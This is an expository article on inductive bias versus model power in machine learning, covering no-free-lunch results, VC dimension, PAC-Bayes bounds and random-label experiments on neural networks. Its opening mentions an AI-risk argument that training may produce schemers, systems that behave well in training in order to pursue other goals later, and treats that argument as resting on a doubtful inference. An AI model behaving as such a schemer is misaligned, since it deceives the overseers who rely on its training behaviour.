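# Inductive bias and model power: what a learner can represent and what it tends to learn

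## Two properties of a learner

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of getting it from a programmer. A spam filter, for instance, uses messages that people have already sorted to derive a rule for sorting new ones. The rule covers far more messages than the examples did, and its behaviour on inputs outside the examples is called its generalisation.

A learner's power is the set of rules it can represent. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one rule over another when both fit the examples equally well. Textbooks have distinguished the two for decades, but people still infer a learner's inductive bias from its power. The old warning that a flexible model must overfit, meaning that it must fit its training data in a way that fails on new data from the same source, rests on this inference. So does a newer argument about AI risk, which says that training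 will probably produce schemers, AI systems that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. The reason given is that most of the systems that would do well in training are schemers.

### Hypotheses, power and bias

A hypothesis is a rule that gives an output for every possible input, including inputs that appear in no example. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, describe a learner that has to work out which blocks stay put on a table. Its two examples are a small blue cube, which stays, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. "Blue blocks stay" and "cubes stay" both fit these examples, but they give different answers for a small blue sphere, and the examples don't show which answer is right. If the learner returns "cubes stay", something other than the data led it to choose that hypothesis over the other.

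In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of inductive bias, which Gordon and desJardins quote: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples. The word "bias" is neutral here and doesn't have its statistical meaning of a systematic error in an estimate.

A learner consists of an architecture (a formula with adjustable numbers in it), a training procedure that sets those numbers, and a starting point. In a neural network, the architecture is the wiring, and the adjustable numbers are the strengths of the connections. Power, also called capacity, expressivity, flexibility or support in the literature, is a property of the architecture. Inductive bias depends on all three parts, so two learners with the same architecture can have different biases.

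Probability puts both properties into one picture. Let P(h) be the probability that the learner gives hypothesis h before it has any data. These probabilities together form a prior over functions. Power is then the set of hypotheses with P(h) above zero, and inductive bias is the way the probability spreads over that set. When data D arrive, free of errors, they eliminate every hypothesis that does not fit. The survivors keep their proportions. For any two hypotheses that both fit,

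P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = P(h₁) / P(h₂).

So wherever the data leave a choice open, the prior alone settles it.

An inductive bias can be a restriction or a preference. A restriction gives some hypotheses a prior of exactly zero, and no amount of data can bring them back, because each update multiplies by that zero. A preference gives some hypotheses less weight than others but leaves them all some, so enough data will overturn it. A restriction is thus the extreme case of a preference. Few real learners store a table of these probabilities. For a neural network, P(h) describes how readily the learner arrives at h. A function that the architecture can represent but training hardly ever reaches is within the network's power but has a very low P(h).

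Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, define the same pair of properties over datasets instead of functions. Their starting point is the evidence for a model M, the probability of producing a dataset D by drawing the model's weights w at random from a prior:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | M, w) p(w) dw.

The support of a model is the range of datasets to which it assigns a probability above zero. Its inductive biases are the relative probabilities of the datasets in that range. The probabilities must add up to one, so a model that covers few datasets can assign each a high probability, while a model that covers many must assign some of them a low probability. The prior determines which datasets get a low probability, and the breadth of the support does not.

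A model's flexibility is different from the complexity of its class. A Gaussian process, for example, places a prior directly on functions. A common version can approximate practically any function but is biased towards very simple ones. Counting parameters doesn't reveal this bias, which depends on the functions those parameters tend to produce.

### Three learners and eight rows

An example small enough to check by hand shows the difference between the two properties. Each rule in the example has three yes/no inputs and one yes/no output, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. There are eight possible input combinations, from 000 to 111, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, known as the Boolean functions of three inputs. In *Is Learning Feasible?*, a lecture at Purdue University, Chan (2020) uses nearly the same set-up to ask whether learning is possible at all.

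Suppose the truth is "the output equals the first input". The learner receives six of the eight rows with their correct labels, while 011 and 100 stay hidden. Two hidden rows allow four combinations of answers, so four of the 256 functions still fit:

| Input | Label given | First input | Majority vote | First and (second or third) | First or (second and third) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
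| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | hidden | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | hidden | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of the four rules is silly. A person might well have guessed the majority vote, which outputs 1 when at least two inputs are 1.

Learner A can represent all 256 functions and has no preference among them, so it returns one of the four at random. On each hidden row, two of the four functions give 0 and two give 1, so Learner A has a 50% chance of being right.

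Learner B can also represent all 256 functions, but it is biased toward those that depend on fewer inputs. "First input" depends on one input and the other three candidates depend on all three, so B returns "first input" and gets both hidden rows right.

Learner C can represent only eight functions: always 0, always 1, each of the three single inputs, and the negation of each input. Only one of these, the correct one, fits the six rows.

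Learner B's preference can be written as a prior that divides a function's weight by ten for each additional input the function depends on. "First input" then outweighs each of its three rivals by 100 to 1, and after the six rows its probability is 100/103, or about 97%. The corresponding probability is 25% for learner A and 100% for learner C.

Now the truth is the exclusive-or of the first two inputs, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree, and the same two rows are hidden. None of learner C's eight functions fits the six labels. The closest is "always 0", which matches four of them and gets both hidden rows wrong. More examples would not help. Learner B succeeds because the exclusive-or is the only function of two inputs or fewer that fits the data. Under the tenfold weighting, it ends with 10/13 of the probability, about 77%. Its lead is smaller than in the previous case because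 the exclusive-or is less simple by B's measure. Learner A is at chance again.

Learner B can fail too. If the truth is the majority vote, the six visible labels are identical to those for "first input", and B returns "first input" and misses both hidden rows. The number of hidden rows that each learner gets right, out of two, comes out as follows:

| Truth | A: all 256, no preference | B: all 256, prefers fewer inputs | C: eight functions only |
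|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1 on average | 2 | 2 |
| Exclusive-or of the first two | 1 on average | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1 on average | 0 | 0 |

Learners A and B have the same power but generalise differently, so even a full description of the 256 functions they can represent would not be enough to tell them apart. Learners B and C differ in power by a factor of 32 but give identical answers when the true function is "first input".

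In *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023) define the bias a task requires as the negative logarithm of the share of data-fitting hypotheses that also generalise. In the table, one of the four functions that fit the data gets both hidden rows right, so the required bias is two bits. Singling out one function among 256 takes eight bits, and the six labels supply six, so the learner has to supply the other two. Learner C does this by deleting functions and learner B by ranking them. Boopathy and colleagues distinguish required bias from expressivity, and observe that a more expressive class may supply more or less of the bias a task needs.

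An older vocabulary obscures the difference between what a learner can represent and what it tends to learn. Gordon and desJardins report a convention that calls a bias "strong" when the hypothesis space is small and "weak" when it is large. They apply it only to the choice of hypothesis space and treat a preference for simple hypotheses separately, as part of the order in which the learner searches. Judged only by the size of its space, learner B has the weakest possible bias, even though it reaches 97% confidence after six rows.

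A smaller set of functions does not guarantee a useful bias either. Nilsson (1998), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, considers the linearly separable functions, those for which a flat surface can divide the 1s from the 0s when the eight inputs sit at the corners of a cube. He gives an example of six labelled corners that only one such function fits. With the six rows in the table above, the same restriction does not help. It cuts the 256 functions to 104, but these include all four that fit the rows, so a learner with no preference among the four still has to guess.

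Many learners used in practice resemble learner B. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes/no questions, can represent any Boolean function. Decision-tree learners are nonetheless biased toward small trees, as the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains in its section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a version for curves, in which a polynomial w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … up to some high power of x is fitted to data. Without further constraints, the polynomial can pass through almost any set of points in countless ways, which is learner A's problem. Learner C excludes the high powers. Learner B keeps them but adds a penalty of γʲwⱼ² to the error for each term, with γ greater than 1, so that a large coefficient on x¹⁵ is penalised far more than the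 same coefficient on x. Learner B therefore fits a straight line to points that lie on one, and uses the higher terms only as far as the data require. Wilson compared a quadratic, a polynomial of degree 15 and a penalised polynomial of degree 15 on three problems of varying complexity, with training sets of various sizes. The penalised polynomial did as well as the others or better throughout.

### Why a learner needs some bias

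Learner A doesn't favour any function over another, so it can only memorise the rows it receives. Each labelled row eliminates exactly half of the remaining functions, leaving 128 of the original 256, then 64, and so on. Of the functions that remain, exactly half give 1 on any row still hidden, even when only one hidden row is left.

Mitchell argued in 1980 that every learner without a bias is in this position. His later textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (1997), works through the argument with a learner that has to predict on which days a person will enjoy a sport, given six attributes of each day, such as sky, wind and temperature. The attributes allow 96 different days and therefore 2⁹⁶ possible concepts of an enjoyable day. A learner confined to conjunctions, such as "sunny and warm", can represent 973 of these. It can generalise, but it cannot represent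 "sunny or cloudy". Allowing all 2⁹⁶ concepts removes this limit but leaves the learner unable to generalise. For any unseen day, each hypothesis that fits the data is matched by another that also fits and differs only in its answer for that day, so a vote among the hypotheses always ties.

Mitchell uses this to define inductive bias more strictly as the smallest set of assumptions that, together with the training data and the new input, would make the learner's answer follow by deduction. These assumptions are claims about the world and can be false. For learner C, the assumption is that the true function is one of its eight. For learner B, it is that the true function is the one that depends on the fewest inputs among those that fit the training data.

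The no-free-lunch theorem generalises the argument to every learner. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) compared learners by their error on inputs outside the training set, averaged over all possible truths with equal weight. With right-or-wrong scoring, every learner has the same average error. For yes/no outputs that average is one half because, as with the twins, whatever a learner answers on an unseen input, half of the truths compatible with its data make that answer wrong.

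*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m observed inputs, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each possible output on any unseen input. In the eight-row example, four functions fit, and two of them give each output on an unseen row.

Learners B and C are no exception. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) go through a table of the same size and find that, of the four truths still possible, any learner's answer is entirely right for one, half right for two and entirely wrong for one. Learner B loses as much when the truth is the majority vote as it gains when the truth is "first input". Low power does not exempt a learner either. Wolpert shows that a low training error, a small-capacity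 hypothesis set and a large training set do not together guarantee a low error on unseen inputs.

The equal weighting is the weak point of this result, which would otherwise make all of machine learning pointless. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that weighting all functions equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is not a neutral starting point. If all 256 functions are equally likely to be the truth, the eight labels are eight independent coin tosses, and six of them carry no information about the other two. Their criticism still leaves the narrower lesson that any procedure that goes from data alone to conclusions must contain an inductive bias.

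Real data are also far from random. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) shows this using compression. Real datasets compress heavily, whereas at most one in 512 of all strings of a given length has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Simple functions are also rare in the eight-row world, where 218 of the 256 functions depend on all three inputs, so a true function drawn at random would suit learner B's preference about 15% of the time. B is a good learner if simple true functions occur much more often than that, and not otherwise. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) expresses this dependence by writing a learner's performance as an inner product over all possible target functions, which in effect measures how well the learner's bias matches the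 targets that actually occur.

A learner can use experience to refine its bias about which targets occur, but its first bias has to come from another source. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to learning from past problems what the next problem will be like, because that is itself a learning problem. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes some fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, and only those that answer correctly survive the day. If the initial population contains every function equally often, then after three days of selection the survivors do no better than chance on a new input on the fourth.

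They add that "prefer the simple hypothesis" is less informative than it appears, since any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. A simplicity bias therefore means little until the measure of simplicity is specified. For example, each of the eight rows can be described by three new yes/no facts: whether most of its inputs are 1, whether the first and second inputs differ, and whether the second and third differ. These facts identify the row as completely as the original inputs do. In the new description, the majority vote depends on one fact and "first input" depends on all three, so Learner B would return the majority vote if given the same six examples in this form.

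### From power to behaviour

Arguments about learners often pass straight from what a model can represent to what training will produce. Most such arguments would be sound for learner A, whose choice depends on nothing but a count of the functions that fit. Whether they hold for learners that have preferences is a question for mathematics and experiment, and five inferences in particular need that test:

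1. The learner can represent many bad solutions, so it will generalise badly.
2. The learner can represent more than another learner can, so its preferences are weaker.
3. The learner can represent the right solution, so it will learn it.
4. The learner can fit anything, so it learns everything equally easily.
5. Most of the solutions that fit the training data have property X, so the trained system will probably have X.

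## How learning theory came to measure bias by the size of the hypothesis set

The first two of these inferences treat the number of hypotheses a learner can represent as a measure of its bias. This idea dates from around 1980, when Mitchell and others began to analyse bias. Their main example was a learner whose only bias came from the limits of its language, and for that learner the size of the hypothesis set is a complete measure of bias.

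### A bias made of language

This learner was Mitchell's candidate-elimination algorithm. It starts with every hypothesis its language can express and removes those that the examples contradict. Mitchell called the set of remaining hypotheses the version space. The algorithm doesn't rank these hypotheses, so it can classify a new input with confidence only when they all agree. In the eight-row example, the version space after six rows is the four functions that still fit. In course notes on concept learning, Riddle (1999) gives the algorithm's inductive bias as the single assumption that the target concept is in the hypothesis space.

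Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, brought the special case of bias as a limit on the hypothesis set into general use. They first defined bias broadly, as anything that influences how a learner draws inferences from its training examples. They noted that some existing programs could express only certain concepts, while others, by Ryszard Michalski, had a human user supply rules for preferring one description to another. They then considered only learners whose bias lies "solely in the concept description language", and called a bias stronger the smaller its set of hypotheses.

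Utgoff and Mitchell wanted a program to detect that its bias was wrong and repair it, and they placed the bias in the language because a program can inspect and extend a language. In an example they worked by hand, the program has to learn when a certain method of integration succeeds. The method works for cos⁵x and cos⁷x, but the program's language has no term for odd integers, so no expression in it fits all the examples. By tracing why the method worked, the program can derive the missing condition and add "odd integer" to its vocabulary. Each repair enlarges the hypothesis set and so, in their terms, weakens the bias. That description is accurate for a learner of this kind, but it leaves out Michalski's preference rules, which can settle a choice between two hypotheses without making the set smaller.

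### Shattering

*Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) introduced a numerical measure of the strength of a bias, and Haussler published a fuller account in 1988 as *Quantifying Inductive Bias*. His measure came from the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who had asked around 1970 how many points a set of hypotheses can label in every possible way.

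Suppose each hypothesis labels the points inside some interval on a line 1 and the points outside it 0. Two points can be labelled in four ways, and intervals can produce all four by covering both points, either one alone, or neither. Three points can be labelled in eight ways, and intervals can produce all of them except 1, 0, 1, because an interval that contains the outer points also contains the middle one. A set of hypotheses "shatters" a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points it shatters. Intervals therefore have a VC dimension of 2.

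The VC dimension doesn't count hypotheses, since there are infinitely many intervals but their VC dimension is finite. It doesn't always follow the number of parameters either. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a family of hypotheses based on sin(θx) that has one parameter, θ, and can shatter sets of any size.

A related quantity, the growth function, is the largest number of different labellings that the hypotheses can produce on m points. For intervals it is m(m + 1)/2 + 1:

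| Points | Labellings that intervals can produce | All possible labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

The growth function doubles with each new point up to the VC dimension and grows only polynomially after that, which is why a small dimension helps with learning. An interval would almost never fit 20 points labeled by coin tosses, so an interval that does fit 20 labeled points probably reflects a real pattern.

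In the eight-row example, learners A and B can represent all 256 functions, so their hypothesis set shatters all eight rows and has dimension 8. Learner C's eight functions produce all eight labellings of the rows 001, 010 and 100, but eight functions can't produce all sixteen labellings of any four rows, so its hypothesis set has dimension 3. The dimension therefore distinguishes C from the other two learners but can't distinguish A from B.

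Haussler used a subtler measure, the dimension of what he called the effective hypothesis space, meaning the hypotheses that an algorithm will explore given the type of target and the number of examples. His main case was conjunctions such as "red and between 5 and 12 in size". One algorithm returns the most specific conjunction that fits, which may use all n attributes, and its dimension is at most 2n. Another looks for the conjunction with the fewest terms. If the target has p terms, this algorithm never returns more than p, so its dimension is at most 4p log(4p√n). With 1,000 attributes and a target of three terms, the two limits are 2,000 and about 100, although both algorithms use the same language. Finding the shortest conjunction is computationally intractable in general, so Haussler proposed a fast approximate method that finds one nearly as short.

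Learner B has two effective dimensions under this approach. If the true function depends on at most one input, B never returns anything outside C's eight functions, and its effective dimension is 3. If the true function can be any function, B's effective dimension is 8. Haussler could therefore account for a learner's preference by converting it into a smaller set, but the conversion requires an assumption about the true function.

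The simpler usage of "inductive bias" leaves out a learner's preferences among hypotheses. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write that restrictions of the hypothesis set "are often called an inductive bias", and they measure a learner's inductive bias by the lowest error that any hypothesis in its set can achieve. Enlarging the set can never raise that error, so by this definition giving a learner more power can never increase its bias, whichever hypotheses it prefers.

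### Where the size of the set decides

In one setting, this identification is a theorem. Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework, called "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning, counts a set of hypotheses as learnable if some learner can, for any positive ε and δ, achieve error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples it needs may depend on ε and δ, but must be the same whichever hypothesis in the set is true and whatever the source of data.

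When the set is finite and contains the truth, a short argument shows that it is learnable. Call a hypothesis bad if its error on new data exceeds ε. Each example exposes a bad hypothesis with probability greater than ε, so the chance that it survives m independent examples is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). The chance that any bad hypothesis survives is at most the sum of these chances, |H|e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. This is below δ once

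m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, a million hypotheses require 169 examples, while 2^1,000,000 hypotheses require about 6.9 million. The argument doesn't depend on how the learner chooses among the hypotheses that fit the examples, because with enough examples, probably none with an error above 10% will still fit.

The general result, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, uses the VC dimension instead of the number of hypotheses. A set of hypotheses is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to that dimension. The theorem assumes yes/no outputs and right-or-wrong scoring. It also assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the same source as the test cases, so it doesn't cover shifts to a new kind of input.

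A matching result deals with hypothesis sets that are too large. If the set can shatter 2m points, then for any learner with m examples there is a distribution of data, and a truth within the set, for which the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A preference among the hypotheses doesn't help here, because the truth can be chosen to go against it, as the majority vote went against Learner B's preference.

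A learner's preferences among hypotheses that fit the examples therefore don't matter in the worst case. Any preference works when there are enough examples for the dimension, and none is safe for every possible target when there are far too few. For a learner such as A, which has no preference, the number of hypotheses matters even outside the worst case, because the chance of a bad choice is the share of bad hypotheses among those that fit the examples. Haussler deliberately chose the worst case because a guarantee that holds for every distribution doesn't require knowing the actual one.

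### From a guarantee to a prediction

When the VC dimension is small and there is enough data, a learner that fits its examples is guaranteed to do well on new ones. A large VC dimension removes this guarantee, but it is a mistake to conclude that the learner will fail. The adversary's result does concern large sets directly, but it shows only that some possible truth defeats the learner and gives no reason to think that the actual truth is that one.

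Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David sum up the adversary's result this way: "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." This is true of learner A, which has no preference among its explanations. Learner B can also explain every possible labelling, but its explanations are not worthless, because it uses a complicated one only when no simpler one fits.

Rademacher complexity, a measure that entered learning theory around 2000, ties power even more directly to the expected risk. With labels written as +1 and −1, it is the average, over random labels σ₁ to σₙ, of the best match that any hypothesis in the set H can achieve:

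𝓡(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ].

A complexity of 1 means that the set can fit any random labels perfectly. On the eight rows, learners A and B both have a complexity of 1. Learner C's is 0.5, because the best of its eight functions matches random labels on an average of six rows out of eight. A hypothesis's error is bounded by its training error plus 2𝓡(H) plus a term for chance. For any set that can fit noise perfectly, the bound is therefore at least 2, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Wilson objects that the bound penalises a model for its ability to fit noise even when the model fits structured data in a simple way. This is why many researchers thought a new theory was needed when experiments showed that neural networks could memorise random labels.

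The bias–variance trade-off led to the same conclusion from classical statistics. Imagine training a learner many times, on different samples from one source. Let f(x) be the truth at input x and g(x) the learner's answer, which varies from run to run. Leaving aside noise in the data, the average squared error is

E[(g(x) − f(x))²] = (E[g(x)] − f(x))² + E[(g(x) − E[g(x)])²].

The first term on the right is the squared bias, in the statistical sense, and the second is the variance, which measures how far the answers scatter. A rigid model tends to have high bias and low variance, and an unconstrained model the reverse. Textbooks illustrated this with a U-shaped curve, on which error falls and then rises as a model becomes more flexible. Some warned that a model with no training error would typically generalise poorly.

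The equation has no term for the size of the hypothesis set. If the truth is "first input", the correct answer for the hidden row 100 is 1. With the six examples fixed, bias and variance can be computed over the learner's own random choices. Learner A answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its squared bias is 1/4, its variance is 1/4, and its expected error is 1/2. Learner B always answers 1, so both terms are zero. If the truth is the majority vote, B's variance is still zero but its squared bias is 1. B's preference removes the variance, and whether it also adds statistical bias depends on the truth. Wilson calls "trade-off" a misnomer for this reason, and gives the polynomial with growing penalties as an example of a flexible model that can keep both terms low.

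### Bishop's polynomial

A well-known example in Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) makes the same slip in Bayesian form. It compares polynomials of different orders by their evidence, the probability each gives to the data. The evidence is highest for an intermediate order. This seems to confirm the usual advice on choosing a model, since low orders can't fit the data and high orders spread their probability over too many possible datasets.

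Wilson calls the result "simply an artifact of a bad prior". Bishop's prior gave every coefficient the same spread, whether it belonged to x or to a high power of x. In a polynomial of order 100, the powers above the tenth therefore account for 89% of the variance of the curve's height at x = 1. The highest powers determine most of the curve's shape, and few curves drawn at random from this prior come close to ordinary data.

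If the variance of each coefficient is half that of the one before, the powers above the tenth contribute about one two-thousandth of the variance at x = 1, and a random polynomial of order 100 looks almost the same as one of order 10. Raising the order further barely lowers the evidence, and the extra terms remain available if they are needed to fit the data. Wilson argues that with a prior of this kind, the evidence could have favoured a polynomial of arbitrarily high order. Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani had already shown something similar in 2000, using sums of waves instead of powers.

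The mathematics in Bishop's example was correct, but the example compared several models under one type of preference, and its conclusion about order held only for that type. Both versions of the order-100 polynomial can represent the same curves, so the number of terms can't explain why only one of them receives a low score.

### Weights instead of counts

An older line of work assigns weights to hypotheses, and some of its results need only a small change to the counting argument. In 1987, Haussler, Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Manfred Warmuth published a result they named after Occam's razor. Fewer than 2^(b+1) hypotheses have a description of b bits or less, so the counting argument can be applied to those alone. If a learner finds a hypothesis of at most 100 bits that fits 730 examples, then with 95% confidence its error is at most 10%. This bound holds however many longer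 hypotheses the learner could have expressed.

This version still needs a cut-off b, fixed in advance. A prior removes the cut-off. Let P(h) be a prior over a countable set of hypotheses, one that could be written out as a list, possibly an endless one. Let R(h) be the expected loss of hypothesis h on new data from the same source, with each loss between 0 and 1, and let R̂(h) be its average loss on n independent training examples. The derivation, which Wilson gives in full, begins with a single hypothesis chosen before the data arrive. For such a hypothesis, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance of a misleading training score:

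Pr[R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t] ≤ e^(−2nt²).

The learner chooses its hypothesis after seeing the data, so the inequality has to cover every hypothesis at once. The counting argument gives each one the same allowance for error. Here, each hypothesis gets a share of the total allowance δ in proportion to its prior. Set its margin t so that

e^(−2nt²) = P(h)δ,

which means that

t = √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n).

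The chance that any hypothesis at all exceeds its margin is at most the sum of P(h)δ over the whole set. The priors sum to at most 1, so this is no more than δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n),

including whichever one the learner picks. The size of the set appears nowhere in this bound. It returns only if the prior is uniform, because P(h) is then 1/|H| and the bound becomes a counting bound again.

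Suppose there are 10,000 examples, δ is 0.05, and the set contains 2^1,000,000 hypotheses. Under a uniform prior, ln 1/P(h) is about 693,000 and the bound adds 5.9 to the training loss. The loss never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative. If a different prior on the same set gives some hypothesis a weight of 2^−500, then ln 1/P(h) for that hypothesis is about 347 and the bound adds 0.13. If the hypothesis fits the training data perfectly, its expected loss on new data is at most 13%, with 95% confidence. Getting the same guarantee with the uniform prior would take about 20 million examples.

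A prior's weights can sum to at most 1, so at most 2^500 hypotheses can have a weight of at least 2^−500. That is a tiny fraction of this set, and once the weight falls below about 2^−29,000 the bound is uninformative again. Like any bias, a prior helps only if it favours hypotheses close to the truth, because a high weight doesn't make a hypothesis fit the data. If the 10,000 labels were coin tosses, the chance that any of the favoured hypotheses fitted them all would be at most 2^−9,500.

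The prior in the bound only has to be fixed independently of the training data. It need not be true, and the learner need not use it. If the learner tends to choose hypotheses that have little weight under this prior, the bound still holds but is loose. A loose bound may therefore reflect the analyst's poor choice of prior rather than poor generalisation by the learner.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester and others developed in the late 1990s, extend the idea to a learner that ends with a probability distribution Q over hypotheses instead of a single one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how far Q has moved from the prior, replaces ln 1/P(h). If Q is spread evenly over 2^100 hypotheses, each with a prior of 2^−500, the divergence is 400 bits, compared with 500 for a single hypothesis, and the added term in the example falls from 0.13 to about 0.12. Both fall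 because the learner doesn't have to single out one of many equally good hypotheses. When Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis, the result is close to the bound above, so the method also covers ordinary models that give a single fixed answer.

In 1964, some years before Vapnik and Chervonenkis published their theory, Ray Solomonoff applied the preference for short descriptions to a set of hypotheses containing every program a computer could run. Each hypothesis has a weight of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. These weights sum to at most 1 if programs are coded so that none is the beginning of another. The set contains a lookup table for every finite list of labels, so its VC dimension is infinite and it isn't PAC learnable. Yet a 500-bit program that fits 10,000 examples has the same margin of 0.13 as before.

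The two verdicts are compatible because they use different definitions of learnability. PAC learning requires a single sample size that is enough whichever hypothesis in the set is true. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also define a weaker notion, nonuniform learnability, which lets the required number of examples depend on the hypothesis the learner is trying to match. A set of yes/no hypotheses is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of PAC-learnable sets. The set of polynomial classifiers of all orders meets this condition because the classifiers of any one order have a finite VC dimension, even though the whole set has an infinite one. Any countable set also meets it, since each hypothesis on its own forms a PAC-learnable set. The learner therefore doesn't have to rule out any order or length, but it needs more examples when the truth is more complicated.

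Solomonoff's method can't be carried out exactly, because no procedure can compute K in general. But the length of any actual description of a hypothesis is an upper limit on K, which is enough to evaluate the bound. Researchers have used the size of compressed files in this way to obtain bounds for real neural networks.

K also depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. Wilson estimates that this program takes a few kilobytes at most and considers that negligible compared with terabytes of data. But in an example with only 10,000 data points, one extra kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, would raise the added term from 0.13 to 0.54.

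## Models that can fit noise and still generalise

If learners generalise badly because they can represent many bad solutions, then enlarging a network that already fits its training data should make it generalise worse. The fit can't improve, and the extra power only lets the network represent more solutions that fail on new data.

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) reports experiments with networks of different sizes, each with a single layer of hidden units between input and output. The networks classified images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to reach zero training error. Test error kept falling as the number of units increased beyond 32, and it did not rise even when the network had more weights than there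 were training examples.

To rule out the possibility that wider networks did better simply because they could represent the truth better, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a tiny network, with four hidden units for MNIST, and changed every label that disagreed with its output. Four units could now represent the truth exactly, so extra units could add only wrong hypotheses. Test error still fell as width increased, even when the researchers randomly changed 5% of the labels, which gave the larger networks noise to memorise. They had put no penalty on the weights, and a different optimiser gave almost identical results. They concluded that something other than size was limiting the networks, perhaps a tendency of training to find small weights.

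### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used a more drastic test. They trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with labels chosen at random. The images, the architecture, the optimiser and its settings stayed the same. These are the results without weight penalties or other explicit measures against overfitting; guessing would score 10%:

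| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Each network had the same power in both runs, so no measure of its hypothesis set can explain why it generalised in one and not in the other. Rademacher complexity doesn't explain the differences between the rows either. All four networks can fit practically any labelling of these 50,000 images, which puts their Rademacher complexity close to its maximum of 1, yet their accuracy on real data ranges from about 50% to 86%.

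Ordinary training fitted the random labels, and took only a small constant factor longer than on the true ones. This counts against one possible defence of the older theory, which is that training reaches only a small part of what an architecture can represent, and that this smaller set is what counts. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that if the reachable set were small, training would have failed to fit the random labels.

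The result also held at a larger scale. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. With true labels and no explicit measures against overfitting, the same architecture classified 59.80% of test images correctly, where guessing would get 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, random cropping and a weight penalty together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so these measures helped, but most of the accuracy did not depend on them.

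Memorising takes surprisingly few weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n examples of d numbers each. Their cropped CIFAR-10 images had 2,352 numbers each, so 102,352 weights would be enough to memorise the whole training set. Each of the four networks had more than ten times that many.

They also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training example, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels instead of jumping to chance. So a network can memorise the noise in a dataset and still pick up the remaining pattern. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that even when all the labels are random, the weights come to line up with the main directions of variation in the images, and that this can help when the network later trains on real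 labels.

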